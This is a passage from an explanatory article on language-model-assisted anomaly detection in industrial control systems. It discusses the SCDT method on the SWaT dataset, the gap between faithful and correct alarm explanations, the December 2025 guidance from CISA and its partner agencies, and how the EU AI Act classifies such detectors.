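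4. A language model (GPT-5-mini) writes a sentence or two on how each sensor normally behaves under each setting of the related actuators.
5. During operation, the program compares a new window with the stored groups for the current settings. If the window fits one of them, it counts as normal.
6. A second call to the language model receives the detector's verdict, the current settings, the stored sentences and a summary of the deviations. It then writes a short diagnosis.

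The ranges in step 3 would be too strict on their own. Each range excludes 1% of normal windows, so if the 13 statistics were independent, 12% of normal windows would fall outside at least one range. The program therefore also accepts windows that are close enough to a group's centre.

On SWaT, SCDT reached an F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.84 for the best of ten other detectors. It came second on two other industrial datasets. Its lead over simple methods is uncertain, because Woo and colleagues took some of the rival scores from earlier papers and list PCA at 0.23 on SWaT, while Ozbek and colleagues got 0.81 with PCA in a different test on that dataset. The F1 scores also measure only the quality of the alarms, not of the text.

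### Fluent, faithful and correct

A fluent explanation can go wrong in two ways. It is unfaithful if it misreports why the detector raised the alarm, and incorrect if it is wrong about the plant. In the earlier tank example, an attacker lowered the reported level, the controller opened the inlet valve, and 78% of the score came from the healthy flow sensor. Here are four invented explanations of that alarm:

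| Explanation | Faithful to the detector? | Correct about the plant? |
|---|---|---|
| "The inlet flow raised the score most, because the flow sensor is faulty." | Yes | No |
| "The level raised the score most, because the level sensor reads too low." | No | Yes |
| "The inlet flow raised the score most, because a false level made the controller open the valve." | Yes | Yes |
| "The outlet pump raised the score most, because the pump is worn." | No | No |

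All four read equally well, so an operator can't tell them apart by their style.

SCDT makes an unfaithful explanation less likely because its language model works from the detector's evidence instead of the raw readings. But while the detector compares numbers, the language model relies partly on stored sentences that describe a trend as an increase, a decrease or no change. If a level normally rises by 0.5 mm a second and now rises by 0.9, the detector can raise an alarm although the word "increase" still fits. The language model then has to rely on the summary of deviations, or it may give a reason other than the one that set off the alarm.

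Woo and colleagues illustrate the explanations with a single SWaT attack, in which someone forced valve MV-101 open and the first tank overflowed. The language model described the tank's level as rising and unstable. It named MV-101 and pump P-101 as the main suspects, but the attack log lists only MV-101.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The first stage in the example has three actuators, and the program had already found that the third, a backup pump, gave no useful information about the level. The text therefore listed both remaining actuators. Picking two of the three at random would have included the right one two-thirds of the time.

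In the same example, the detector's score also peaked at about 1,600 seconds, roughly 150 seconds before the labelled attack began. If that peak was a false alarm, a useful explanation would have helped the operator dismiss it. A language model given the verdict "anomaly" and asked for a diagnosis may well name a plausible cause instead.

Researchers could test both faithfulness and correctness on recordings they already have. To test faithfulness, they could replace the readings of the variable named in the text with normal ones and see whether the score falls. They could also alter the evidence and see whether the text changes. Repeating the explanation for the same alarm would show whether the named causes stay the same. To test correctness, they could compare the named components with the attack list. With the 36 SWaT attacks that affected the plant, a success rate of 60% would have a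 standard error of about eight percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a useful method from guesswork. Woo and colleagues report no test of this kind.

Sometimes the language model also determines whether the operator gets an alarm. Woo and colleagues describe it as a layer that leaves the detector's decisions unchanged, which is true only in clear cases. When the combination of pump and valve settings is unfamiliar and the program can't match the window with confidence, the language model labels the window "normal" or "anomaly". Such cases may be common on SWaT, where 47% of the combinations in the attack recording never occur in the normal one. If the model wrongly labels a window "normal", the operator gets no alarm and has nothing to check. It would be safer to show the operator the unfamiliar combination and leave the decision open.

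### The joint guidance of December 2025

Government agencies have taken a position on this use of language models. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with seven partner bodies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The US National Security Agency, one of the partners, announced the guidance on 3 December 2025 (NSA, 2025).

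The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can invent plausible but false information. A program that drafts a diagnosis for an operator to check is compatible with this advice, but one that can cancel an alarm is much harder to justify.

The agencies are more concerned with the quality of data than with its volume. Consistent sensor readings are hard to collect from equipment spread over many sites, and rare situations that matter for safety are hard to capture. Gathering the data in one place also creates a security risk, because an intruder who steals it can plan a more precise attack. The agencies therefore prefer that plants send data out to a separate AI system with no permanent connection back into the control network.

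They also warn that models drift when production changes, and they recommend regular validation and updates. They don't discuss how readings from a slow fault can get into the new training data, though they list tampering with training data among the risks.

In their guidance, the agencies describe false alarms as a safety problem as well as a nuisance. False alarms distract operators, add to their mental workload and can lead to further mistakes or needless shutdowns. The agencies advise comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real events. A good F1 score on a test set with a high proportion of attacks conceals this comparison. In the agencies' fictional example of a system that predicts generator failures, every alarm has to come with context and wrong alarms have to be rare, but the agencies don't say how rare.

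An opaque model is hard to correct and audit and can lengthen recovery after a failure, so the authorities encourage operators to ask for explanations and to choose interpretable models where possible. But they call it "an open question" whether current explanation techniques are adequate for operational technology. They also want staff to be able to check the AI's output by other means, including separate sensors and their own senses, and to keep practising manual operation.

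All of this is voluntary. The agencies also advise plants to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. For some plants, that technology will be fixed limits or a linear model.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act creates legal duties, but whether they apply to a detector depends on its purpose. The heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, these include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, and users must be able to interpret the output.

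A 2026 amendment to the Act postponed these duties. It took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for systems used in critical infrastructure.

The amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems meant only to assist users or improve performance have no safety function. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a system with another purpose still counts as a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health, safety or property.

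The European Commission has drafted guidelines on how to apply these rules. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, for critical infrastructure the draft covers only systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. It excludes systems that only provide information and systems intended exclusively for cybersecurity. The Commission says its examples are not exhaustive and may change.

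The same network could therefore be classified either way. The table gives a plausible reading for a water plant, but a regulator or court might disagree.

| Use of the detector | Probably high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Looks only for intruders and alerts the security team | No, because its only purpose is cybersecurity |
| Suggests when to service a pump | No, unless a wrong suggestion would endanger someone |
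| Warns operators of both attacks and dangerous faults | Unclear |
| Closes a valve automatically to prevent a dangerous overflow | Yes |

The third row describes most of the detectors in this literature. They respond to any departure from normal, so a provider who also advertises them for finding faults can't easily claim that they serve cybersecurity alone. But a detector that only displays a warning may count as informative. That depends largely on whether the plant has other protection, such as a float switch that stops the inflow whatever the detector does. If operators rely on the detector alone, a missed anomaly could endanger people.

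Robots come under different rules. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that AI in machinery now has to comply only with that sector's safety law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) obliges the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI safety components to the machinery rules. A detector that stops a robot arm before it hits someone would probably have to meet those requirements.

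Even for a high-risk system, a provider might meet a duty to make the output interpretable by documenting what the score means, how often the alarm is wrong and what the operator should do next. The duty doesn't clearly require every alarm to name the faulty component.

### When an unexplained alarm is enough

Some researchers think operators will not adopt a detector unless it explains its alarms. Communications of the ACM's *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks* reports on a University of Bristol group that adds explanations to its detector to encourage operators to use machine learning. The counterargument is that a well-tested alarm can be useful without an explanation, as long as it only prompts someone to check. Plants already rely on such alarms. For example, a high-level alarm on a tank doesn't show whether a valve, a pump or a sensor is at fault.

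The LEAG interviews partly support this view. A field operator has to inspect the equipment anyway, and may hear a strange engine noise that no sensor in the control room picks up. An explanation of the alarm adds little if the inspection is quick and covers everything that could be wrong.

"Well-tested" is a demanding condition, though. To be 95% sure that a detector raises no more than one false alarm a week on average, an engineer has to run it for three weeks without any, assuming that false alarms occur independently. To be equally sure that it catches at least 90% of faults of a certain kind, the engineer has to stage 29 of them, and the detector has to catch them all. Neither test requires understanding the network, but the results apply only to conditions like those during the test. Catching 29 blocked filters, for example, doesn't show that the detector would catch a falsified level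 reading.

How much work an explanation saves depends on how often the alarms are right. Suppose a plant has 50 devices and a technician checks them one by one until the faulty device turns up. Without guidance, this takes 25.5 checks on average. If a ranked list puts the faulty device in its top five 60% of the time, close to what residual ranking achieved with neural networks, and is otherwise uninformative, the average falls to 13. But after a false alarm there is no faulty device to find, so the technician checks all 50 with or without the list.

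| Share of alarms that are real | Average checks without a list | Average checks with a list | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28 | 17 | 40% |
| 50% | 38 | 32 | 17% |
| 10% | 48 | 46 | 3% |

When most alarms are false, a list of possible sources of the fault saves hardly any work, and the plant would gain more from a better threshold. A false alarm is easier to handle when the operator has information that helps them recognise a harmless cause, such as a record of a similar event last month that turned out to be a filter flush, or a note that someone has just started a backup pump. LEAG's dashboard offers both kinds of help, but its ring chart only helps the operator find the source of a fault.

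Unexplained alarms are hardest to justify where checking them is expensive or slow. If operators can only check an alarm by stopping production, they will want a reason first. If a tank will overflow in ten minutes, they don't have time to inspect 50 devices.
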